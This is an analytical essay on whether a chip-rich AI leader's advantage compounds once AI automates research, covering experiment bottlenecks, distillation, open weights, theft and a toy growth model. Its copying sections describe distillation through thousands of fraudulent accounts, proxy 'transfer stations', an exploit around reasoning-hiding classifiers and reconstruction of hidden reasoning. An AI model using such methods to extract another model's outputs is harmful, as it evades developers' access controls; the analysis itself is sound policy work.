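Once AI does the research, a leader with ten times the follower's chips has ten times as much of both inputs, AI labour and experiment compute. It therefore does ten times as much research, however easily one input can substitute for the other. When experiment compute is the limit, extra AI labour adds little for either side, but the leader still runs ten times as many experiments as the follower.

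The bottleneck limits the benefit of having better AI researchers. If the leader alone makes its AI labour a hundred times as productive, its research effort rises from 10 times the follower's to 39 times. Further improvement can raise this advantage to at most 57 times, and it falls back to 10 times once the follower's models improve as much. If labour and compute were substitutes, the leader's gains from better models would have no such ceiling.

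With a constant tenfold advantage in research effort, the leader's lead in software efficiency eventually levels off, because the leader reaches the harder ideas first. If each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, the lead levels off at tenfold. It would level off higher if returns diminished less steeply, and duplicated work across parallel projects would lower that level.

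The Gemini researcher guesses that ten times the chips would already make progress five times as fast with the same people. If ten times the labour and compute makes progress at most ten times as fast, automation could at most double that advantage, from five times to ten. The LessWrong estimates imply a similar proportional rise, from 2.7 times to 6.

The leader can run proportionally more experiments than the follower only if useful experiments don't have to grow with its models. If only experiments near the size of its largest models are useful, a leader that uses ten times the chips to train models ten times as large can run no more of these experiments than the follower. Its models are better because they are bigger, but its research is no faster. More efficient algorithms don't help either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion.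 To speed up its research, the leader would have to train smaller models than its compute allows.

### Tasks that still need people

Human researchers can also be the bottleneck. Tadepalli models AI research as a large set of tasks that are complements, so fast work on one cannot easily make up for slow work on another. AI can become more efficient, producing more research per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and more capable, leaving fewer tasks that need people. In the model, a 1% advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%.

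Progress speeds up on its own only if both elasticities are high enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If only efficiency improves, AI does its tasks faster, but research is still held up by the tasks that people do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

When human tasks are the limit, extra chips add little. Even with unlimited compute, research effort cannot exceed

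human researchers ÷ (human-only share of tasks)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, so if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited compute raises research effort to only 5.9 times what people would achieve alone. The number of chips doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose both sides have the same number of human researchers. The follower's chips supply ten times as much research labour as its people do, and the leader's chips supply a hundred times as much. In Tadepalli's model, their research effort, with human researchers alone set at 1, is then:

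| Share of tasks AI can do | Follower | Leader | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 6.2 |

While people still do half the tasks, ten times the chips produce only about 30% more research. Unlike a shortage of experiment compute, this shortage of human labor takes away most of the leader's advantage. It would also make China's larger supply of science graduates matter more. But the bottleneck eases as AI takes over more tasks.

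Tadepalli estimated both kinds of improvement from recent trends to find out which is the bottleneck. The capability estimate uses the "time horizons" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Tadepalli combined the growth of these horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite and found that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The efficiency estimate relies mainly on how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a science benchmark has fallen.

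Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations, and both were fast enough for self-sustaining acceleration in 49%. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as a probability, because the data are too noisy and describe past rather than current AI development.

In the long run, research effort is proportional to the number of chips if efficiency is the bottleneck, and to the number of human researchers if capability is. Tadepalli's result therefore suggests that human researchers will stop being the bottleneck before chips do, and that a leader with ten times the chips will eventually have ten times the research effort.

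But the model's "compute" includes only the chips that run AI researchers, not those used for experiments, so we cannot use it to judge whether a shortage of experiments would stop an acceleration. The model also assumes that a longer time horizon on METR's software and research tasks means a larger automated share of AI research. An AI system could complete long programming tasks and still choose poor experiments. Nobody has a complete list of research tasks to check this assumption against, but Epoch AI has made a first attempt, with more than sixty tasks rated by how far AI can automate them.

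Even if AI research accelerates, the leader may not extend its lead in every kind of work. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI improves quickly at optimising algorithms but not at broader work, for which good training data may be scarce. The leader's advantage in AI research could then grow while its advantage in most economically valuable work stayed the same.

### Training runs take months

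A new training method produces a better AI researcher only after someone has trained a model with it, and the largest training runs take months. If each round of improvement takes three months and makes research 20% faster, research will be about twice as fast after a year (1.2^4 ≈ 2.1). With monthly rounds, it would be almost nine times as fast (1.2^12 ≈ 8.9).

If training a model takes both sides equally long, the delay doesn't shrink the leader's existing advantage, but it makes the advantage compound more slowly and gives the follower more time to learn what the leader has done. The leader can use its extra chips to train a model of the same size faster, but then it can't use them to train a bigger one. Some improvements, such as better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks), need no new training run.

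Laboratories also need time to fit AI into their existing work. Chan and colleagues think this delay could reduce the acceleration, but they still find at least some speed-up plausible.

### Methods that work better at scale

Some algorithmic advances favour the side with more chips even if people do all the research. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed a small Transformer's modern improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changed efficiency by less than a factor of two, and together they accounted for less than a factor of ten.

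The team found much of the missing gain when it compared models of different sizes. It trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters, as well as slightly smaller LSTMs, the kind of network that Transformers replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the large training runs of 2023, where switching from LSTMs to early Transformers would have improved efficiency about 350-fold. Rebalancing model size and training data, which also helps more at large scale, added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement the team could explain. In small training runs, the total improvement might be only 20-fold.

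A method like this can widen the gap even if both sides adopt it on the same day. In the team's extrapolation, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year while training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. This implies an exponent of ln 1.63 ÷ ln 4.1 ≈ 0.35, so ten times the compute makes the advantage 10^0.35 ≈ 2.2 times as large. If both sides switched from LSTMs to Transformers, a leader with ten times the compute would see its lead grow from 10-fold to 22-fold, measured by the compute LSTMs would need to match each side.

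The gap widens only once for each new method. After both sides have switched to Transformers, the follower again needs ten times its present chips to match the leader. Gundlach and colleagues similarly point out that the same series of models can show rapid algorithmic progress when measured against LSTMs and none when measured against ordinary Transformers.

The numbers are uncertain because the 2023 training runs used more than a million times as much compute as the smallest runs in the team's fit. A small error in the estimate of how LSTMs scale would change the result considerably, and researchers have put far less effort into scaling LSTMs than into scaling Transformers. The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out most of the progress from reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

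## The case that followers keep pace by copying

Research feedback depends on each model helping to build the next, and a rival may be able to start from a model the leader built. Suppose a leader's seventh model helps to build its eighth. A follower who gets access to the eighth can use it to build a ninth without having paid for the research behind the seventh and eighth. Automated research could then make a lead harder to keep, because the leader's most valuable product is also the tool for building the next model.

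The follower skips the earlier costs, but that alone doesn't put it ahead. The leader had the eighth model first. Both sides now have equally good AI researchers, but the leader can run ten times as many.

Still, a follower can stop a lead from compounding without ever overtaking the leader. Suppose the leader's software efficiency doubles six times a year, and the follower's own research doubles its efficiency once. Without copying, the follower is five doublings behind after a year and ten after two. If it acquires all the leader's current methods every six months, it is never more than 2.5 doublings behind, which means the leader is at most about 5.7 times as efficient. How often and how completely the follower copies limits the lead, even though the leader's own research remains six times as fast.

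### Refusing access

A leader can try to prevent copying. It can keep its best models for its own research and sell weaker or narrower ones, limit how much outsiders use the models it sells, or forbid customers to train competing models.

A company that withholds a model loses revenue it could spend on chips. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, only to selected partners. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*, dates the public release of Mythos to the second week of June. The general public, including any distillers, therefore got access about two months after the partners did.

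Usage limits have to be very tight to stop copying. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee about the most detailed case so far, in which Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions with Claude. That averages about 670 per account, which one busy programmer could plausibly reach. A limit low enough to catch such accounts would drive away ordinary customers. Limits work better against a follower that wants to rent the model as a standing research workforce, because that follower would need heavy use every day.

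Contracts offer even less protection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all concluded that the distillers had breached their terms of service, but a company that uses what LawAI describes as thousands of fraudulent accounts has already decided to ignore those terms. None of these measures protects against theft of the weights.

### Methods, staff and known results

Epoch AI asks whether each route by which advances spread helps the side with few chips much more than the side with many. Its researchers think published methods and staff moves mostly do not, because methods and staff move in both directions. Large American laboratories also read the academic literature. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one.

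The test suits Epoch AI's question of whether copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of chips. Copying doesn't have to achieve that much to stop a lead from compounding. Suppose the leader finds six useful methods in a year, the follower finds a different one, and both publish everything. Each ends up with seven, so the follower gains six from the exchange and the leader gains one. The leader still has ten times the effective compute because it still has ten times the chips, but it has lost the software lead that its faster research would have built.

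That result requires the leader to publish, and leading American companies reveal little about how they train their best models. Chinese developers are more open, and according to Brookings, many release model weights with detailed technical reports. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan described how Z.ai adopted DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a design that cuts the memory and computation a model needs for long texts. OpenAI or Anthropic could adopt it just as easily. Publication may therefore now help the leaders more than it helps the followers.

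Staff who change employers take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed. Epoch AI cites researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French developer with far less compute, but others move to developers that offer higher pay and more chips. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. However, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, reports that a growing share of top researchers who studied in China stay to work there, which could reduce the flow of talent to America over time.

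A follower can also learn just from knowing that something works. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the general design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Epoch AI roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute.

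Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, spread even faster. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage*, Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, estimated that DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 by about two months. He said o1 was basically reinforcement learning, though some people had thought it must depend on an elaborate search technique. A competitor who knew that the simple method worked therefore had most of what it needed. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative. The two-month gap understates OpenAI's head start, since OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

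A follower who knows that a method works still has to train a model, though. Epoch AI points out that even a follower who understood everything on release day would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving. Followers also still pay for many experiments. Final training runs take less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and MiniMax, when they should take most of it if copying had largely replaced research.

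SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, finds that open models are catching up faster. It divides recent history into eras, each beginning when a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model. In each era, open models have caught up in half the time they took in the one before. But this is the time needed to match the era's first closed model, and the leader may have released several better ones by then.

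### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation passes Epoch AI's test most clearly, because a frontier laboratory has no stronger model to learn from and has to teach its models new skills largely through reinforcement learning. The Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that reinforcement learning now takes more than half of American companies' computing resources, up from 5% in early 2024. A follower can skip much of the trial and error by collecting the stronger model's successful solutions and training on them.

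A follower first chooses prompts, which lets it target particular skills (CNAS, 2026). It then records the stronger model's answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, reports that Reuters journalists found many examples of this in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

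Distillation needs little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process). Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming about 10,000 tokens per exchange. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from Claude in five months, over ten times the number in its February report.

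DeepSeek's own experiments also reveal a limit. The company trained several Qwen models on R1's output, and the smaller ones retained much less of its ability:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
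| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

A follower therefore still needs enough chips to train and run a fairly large model. If it wants the model to reason well in a wide range of settings, it also needs to do its own reinforcement learning, because imitation alone rarely achieves this. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites Anthropic's point that collecting and using the data also takes substantial compute. Chip controls therefore restrict distillation too.

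### How much distillation is worth

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. Part of the evidence is that Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models are also evidence. They probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. However, the mini models do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge. Savings in tokens or parameters also don't convert directly into savings in compute.

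ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how IFP estimated that distillation cuts the American lead by 6.5 months. IFP starts from an estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. From the past relationship between compute and capability, it calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's R1 experiments to estimate how much distillation reduces that lead. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that others observe.

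80,000 Hours describes IFP's result as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The arithmetic is consistent with this. If a factor of 16, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, then each doubling is worth 3.25 months, and 6.5 months is two doublings, or a factor of four. Distillation would therefore shrink a 16-fold gap to a fourfold one, which fits Epoch AI's "several times".

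Both estimates rely on the same few experiments, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. In those experiments, DeepSeek was copying its own model and could see all of the model's reasoning, while outsiders who copy Claude or GPT see less of those models' reasoning.

The observed lag may also understate the true one, because distilled models can do better on well-known benchmarks than on other work. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. If the true lag is nine months, distillation and all other factors together have made up only four of the 13 months. By IFP's conversion, that equals having 2.3 times the chips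 rather than four times.

The 13-month estimate could also be too low. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, whereas IFP's conversion gives about 11 months. The baseline also seems to assume that much copying has already happened. The earlier estimate that Gundlach and colleagues examined, a 22,000-fold gain in software efficiency between 2012 and 2023, is about 2.5-fold a year. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, so effective compute grew about tenfold a year. At that rate, a leader with 16 times the chips and the same software efficiency as its follower would be about 14 months ahead. A follower that had to discover every method itself would be about 24 months behind, because that is how long ago the leader had a sixteenth of its present compute.

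If so, IFP's 13 months apply to a follower that cannot distil but already knows the leader's algorithms, and the other channels could help followers at least as much as distillation does. ChinaTalk also argues that 6.5 months understates what Chinese developers gain by following. Its example is that frontier laboratories pay a premium for training environments and specialist datasets, which suppliers sell to others for much less some months later.

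Other estimates of distillation's effect are no more certain. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the Chinese lag could almost double without distillation. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has come closer to testing the effect. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. His statement supports the view that distillation matters a great deal, but it is one executive's judgement of one company, and nobody outside ByteDance has measured the loss.

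### A fixed discount or a fixed delay

These estimates describe the effect of distillation at one moment, when AI was doing only part of the research. They can mean two very different things for a leader that speeds up.

Distillation might always divide the leader's advantage in effective compute by the same number. If that number is four, a lead that would have grown from 20-fold to 40-fold to 80-fold grows from 5-fold to 10-fold to 20-fold instead. The lead is smaller each year than it would be without distillation, but it still doubles.

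Alternatively, distillation might bring the follower to the level the leader's public models had reached some months earlier. Measured in months, the lead would then stay about the same rather than compound, however fast the leader moves.

The way distillation works favours the second description. A better teacher model provides better examples, so each American release improves the follower's training data without any effort by the follower. Epoch AI measures an average lag of seven months between Chinese and American models, which is compatible with this but doesn't prove it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 quickly lost its high ranking, as is typical of a fast follower. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that it ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026, soon after its release, and ninth by mid-September, because American companies had since released better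 models.

But the small Qwen models show how a fixed delay could grow. If the leader's models become much larger than any the follower has the compute to run, the follower's copies will retain a smaller share of each new teacher's abilities. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

### Borrowed researchers

A follower can also put someone else's model to work as a researcher, with no need to train on its output.

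Open-weight models make it easier for followers to keep pace. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Anyone with chips can therefore run AI researchers that are only a few months behind the best public ones. This limits how much better the leader's AI researchers can be, but not how many more it can run.

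Renting a closed model gives the follower a newer model and eases its compute shortage, because the model runs on chips the follower doesn't own. But the owner or its government can cut off access overnight. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Fable 5, Anthropic's latest model, and Anthropic switched off access for everyone. It restored access on July 1, after the government lifted the restrictions, according to the Atlantic Council.

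The leader can't switch off stolen weights, and they can include models it has never released. But stealing them doesn't give the follower any more chips to run them on, and they become outdated. If the leader's efficiency doubles every two months, a six-month-old copy is behind by a factor of eight, so the follower has to keep stealing newer models. Stealing the methods would be more useful, since the follower could apply them to its own next model.

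### Attempts to stop the copying

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers and use automated classifiers to spot attempts to extract it. In August 2026 researchers found an exploit that still gave Chinese companies access to the reasoning, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved to close it. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation. It expects its new measures to cost it perhaps 5% to 7% of its revenue.

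Early results from safeguards against distillation look impressive. Anthropic estimates that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data, and OpenAI's own testers went from recovering hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts to under 1%. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through foreign proxies. Some of these stations also sell their users' prompts and the answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions.

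Hiding a model's reasoning protects least against copying in programming, which is already AI's largest contribution to AI research. When Claude works as a programmer, it edits files and runs tests on the customer's machine, so the customer sees every action it takes. A Chinese laboratory can train on those actions, check the resulting code by running it, and improve its model further through its own reinforcement learning. Distillers also seem to want programming ability, since MiniMax's campaign, which focused on programming by AI agents, made up about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February.

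Fudan University cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working together on detection by sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded to advance safety research.

The US government has moved more slowly, from describing the problem to threatening penalties. In April 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions on companies that extract American models, and the White House issued a memorandum on foreign distillation campaigns, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of aggressive, targeted distillation on an industrial scale. The White House has also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 with illicitly obtained data and banned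 American chips in Thailand, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations.

China denies that it extracts capabilities from American models. In Chengdu its officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments. They are right that the technique is standard. American developers routinely distil their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for doing so. Washington objects to the use of false accounts, the evasion of access rules and the use of the results to compete. Several leading Chinese laboratories also dispute that distillation explains their progress. Some have asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its output.

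If the American measures work, Chinese models should fall further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. But the United States tightened its rules on renting chips abroad at around the same time, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips, so we could not infer from a longer lag how much of the earlier progress had come from distillation.

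### Automated research in China

A follower that copies the leader's models can also build its own research loop. At the Zhongguancun Forum in March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Chow quotes her as saying she saw "an implementable and actionable path" towards it. By May, Chinese developers had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in claiming that their models were already speeding up their research.

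No independent measurement supports these claims, and American companies' statements about themselves deserve similar caution. If both sides' claims are roughly right, the leader loses the advantage of being the only one with automated researchers. A leader with ten times the chips would still do more research, because it could run more AI researchers and experiments. Automation would probably also make copying faster, because reproducing a known result is a better-defined task than discovering a new one, and AI systems have so far done best on well-defined tasks.

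Some researchers at Chinese laboratories doubt that a company can go from copying models to automating research. They suggest that AI systems that build their own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure, which companies that rely on distillation will not have developed. A former ByteDance researcher quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said that some laboratories had distilled Claude "just to be fast" instead of building independent infrastructure. Distillation saves months now but may leave followers less able to run thousands of experiments when AI systems can do the work.

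Zhang's ban at ByteDance reflects this worry. The Chinese technology outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation would at best let the company keep closing the gap, and that it would be difficult to surpass the leaders that way. The Information reported another motive, fear of the White House. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that unless China moved from imitation to originality, it would "forever be a follower". ByteDance can afford to fall behind for a while because it earns money elsewhere, but start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai cannot wait as long.

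### Models that outsiders cannot query

A rival that distills a model trains on its answers, so it cannot learn from a model that only the leader's staff can use. This makes the internal use of unreleased models the most important part of the argument about copying. At the leading laboratory, an unreleased model writes code, runs experiments and helps choose the next ones. This work produces a better training method and a record of what failed, and the laboratory has no reason to show either to customers. Rivals see nothing until the laboratory sells a model that benefited from the work.

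Followers can use distillation to copy what a released model does, including some skills that are useful in research. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents on programming problems. But a model's answers don't reveal how the leader trained it so efficiently. The follower gets a more capable model, but its software for training the next one is little better than before, and it has to wait for another release to learn from.

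Theft and staff moves can give followers access to unreleased models and the methods behind them, which is why security inside the laboratory matters more as research becomes automated. Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, so a leader can prevent it for as long as it keeps the model to itself. ChinaTalk guesses that American companies add about two months to their real lead by withholding their best models. If a leader's efficiency doubles six times a year, two months is one doubling. Withholding its best models for a year would put it six doublings, or a factor of 64, ahead of anything a distiller could query, but it would have to fund that year without selling its best product.

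## When a fixed compute ratio produces a growing gap

The three positions disagree about a handful of quantities, and a small model helps to sort out which of them decide whether a lead keeps growing. The model is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast. It leaves out copying at first and gives both sides the same rule of progress:

growth rate of A = θ × (C^s × A^φ)^λ × A^(−β)

- A is software efficiency and C is physical compute.
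- C^s × A^φ is research input, the amount of useful research a side does.
- s is the dependence of research on chips. With 1% more chips, research input rises by s%.
- φ (phi) is the strength of the feedback. When software efficiency rises by 1%, research input rises by φ%.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, doubling research input less than doubles the pace of progress.
- β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each 1% of efficiency already gained slows further growth by β%.
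- θ (theta) is a constant for everything else, including the number of human researchers, and is the same on both sides.

Tadepalli uses the same basic law of progress. If research input grows steadily, the returns to research (r) are λ/β. The examples below use λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so r = 1.2. With these values, doubling research input makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling efficiency slows progress by about 29% unless research input rises too.

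### How automation enters the model

Suppose research depends equally on experiments and labour, so that research input is the square root of experiment compute times the square root of labour. The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is then 1, which is between the low and high estimates in the dispute over bottlenecks.

As long as people do all the research and both sides employ the same number of them, chips matter only for running experiments. That gives s = 0.5 and φ = 0, because better software doesn't increase the supply of researchers.

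AI labour is proportional to effective compute, C × A. If AI does half the research labour, the exponent on chips is s = 0.75, with 0.5 coming from experiments and 0.25 from AI labour. The exponent on software efficiency is φ = 0.25, all of it from AI labour. Once AI does all the research labour, s rises to 1 and φ to 0.5.

Automation therefore makes research depend more on chips, which helps the side that has more of them. It also creates the feedback from software to research.

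### The long-run ratio

Suppose both sides' compute grows at the same steady rate. More compute speeds up research, while rising difficulty slows it down. If the feedback is weak enough, these effects eventually balance and efficiency grows at a constant rate. C^(sλ) × A^(φλ−β) must then stay constant, since otherwise the growth rate would still be changing.

Both sides settle at the same growth rate, so this expression must have the same value for both. The leader has k times the follower's compute. Write a for the leader's software efficiency divided by the follower's. Then

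k^(sλ) × a^(φλ−β) = 1

and therefore

a = k^(sλ/(β−φλ)) = k^(rs/(1−rφ))

The ratio of effective compute is k times as large. With k = 10 and r = 1.2, the results are:

| Research labour | s | φ | Software ratio | Effective-compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| Half automated | 0.75 | 0.25 | 19 | 190 |
| Fully automated | 1 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

These leads are enormous, but they all stop growing. The gap grows indefinitely only if feedback is strong. With weak feedback, it widens until it reaches a new constant size.

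The constant depends heavily on r and the chip ratio. With full automation, the software ratio levels off at about 22 if r is 0.8, 100 if r is 1, and a million if r is 1.5. A leader with twice the follower's chips would end up with 8 times its software efficiency under full automation, compared with 1,000 times for a leader with ten times the chips.

### The threshold

The formula has a finite limit only when rφ is below 1. Above 1, each doubling of efficiency increases research by more than enough to produce the next doubling, even though ideas get harder to find. Progress can then accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. The leader starts accelerating sooner, and its lead grows without limit. If rφ is exactly 1, the leader's efficiency grows at a constant multiple of the follower's rate, so the ratio of their efficiencies also grows without limit.

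Full automation alone doesn't ensure strong feedback. Divergence requires r above 2 when φ = 0.5, but only above 1 when φ = 1. Estimates of r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* fall on both sides of 1, so φ matters a great deal.

The dispute about experiments is largely about φ. If better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, as Forethought argues, research input is proportional to A × C and φ is 1. With r = 1.2, the lead then grows without end.

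If only near-frontier experiments count, chips and software raise research input solely through AI labour. With s = 0.5 and φ = 0.5, the software ratio levels off at about 32 instead of 1,000. The lead can therefore level off or diverge at the same r and degree of automation, depending on which experiments researchers need.

To see how a diverging gap differs from one with a very large limit, suppose φ = 1, the two sides begin with equal software, and the leader has ten times as many chips as the follower, with both stocks fixed. At the start, the follower's efficiency is doubling once a year and the leader's is improving about four times as fast. The leader is 12 times as efficient as the follower after one year, about 690 times after two, and more than 4 million times after three. Over those three years, the follower's own efficiency improves tenfold.

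Seven months later, the formula makes the leader's efficiency infinite. No real system can be infinitely efficient, so one of the exponents has to change first. For example, a hard limit on some kinds of algorithmic improvement would reduce r as a side approached it. We can use a model with constant exponents to predict that a lead would start growing at an accelerating rate, but not to predict where that growth would stop.

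### A large ratio can be a short lag

Below the threshold, a thousandfold lead in software efficiency amounts to about 30 months of progress if compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

The lag is the number of months by which the follower's chip stock trails the leader's. Once any differences in the starting positions have faded, it is the same whether people or AI systems do the research. Automation increases the progress made in those months. In the long run, software efficiency grows 1.7-fold a year with human researchers, 3.2-fold with half the labour automated and almost 16-fold with full automation.

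This result requires weak feedback. With strong feedback, the follower's smaller chip stock delays its own take-off by an ever larger number of doublings.

### Widening that looks like compounding

A lead can grow for years before it levels off. As the lead nears its limit, the remaining distance on a logarithmic scale shrinks at a rate of λ × s × the growth rate of compute. With half the research labour automated and compute growing 2.5-fold a year, that rate is 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.92 ≈ 0.41 a year, so the remaining distance halves about every 1.7 years.

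Suppose both sides start from the human-research ratio of 4 and automate at the same moment. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the follower reach its new long-run pace at once. The software ratio then develops as follows:

| Years after automation | Half automated | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 87 |
| 2 | 11 | 280 |
| 3 | 13 | 500 |
| 5 | 16 | 800 |
| Limit | 19 | 1,000 |

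After three years of partial automation, the leader's advantage has more than tripled. The yearly growth factor falls from 1.9 to 1.4 to 1.2 over that period, which is evidence against compounding, though the total increase could easily be mistaken for it.

Even that sign might be hard to read, because laboratories will automate research gradually. Each new step increases s and φ, which raises the limit and starts another period of widening. Several steps in a row could look like endless compounding, although each has its own limit. The leader would probably also take each step first, which would temporarily widen the gap beyond the figures here.

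If both sides' chip stocks stopped growing, the limits would be the same, but the ratio would approach them ever more slowly.

### Adding the copying

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, includes an equation for a follower that both does research and learns from the leader:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × capability gap

Here δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader is 10 points ahead and δ is 0.1, the follower gains one point that month from copying, plus whatever its own research yields.

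Write ν (nu) for the leader's monthly progress and a for the follower's progress from its own research. (This a is a speed, unlike the software ratio above.) The leader adds ν to the gap each month, while the follower removes a through research and δ × gap through copying. The gap stops changing when these are equal:

resting gap = (ν − a) ÷ δ

The gap shrinks if it is larger than this and grows if it is smaller. The follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research alone, because there is less to copy as the gap narrows and nothing to copy once it closes.

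For the same reason, a follower six months behind may need much longer than six months to catch a leader that stops. Gan uses this difference to work out how much of the follower's progress comes from copying, assuming a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. In the version of his model where AI speeds up research, these assumptions imply that δ is 10.6% a month and that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

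Both targets are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the 81% follows from assumptions rather than measurement. A simpler calculation with constant speeds shows how much such a figure depends on them. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, a four-month lag implies that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress, while an eight-month lag implies 58%.

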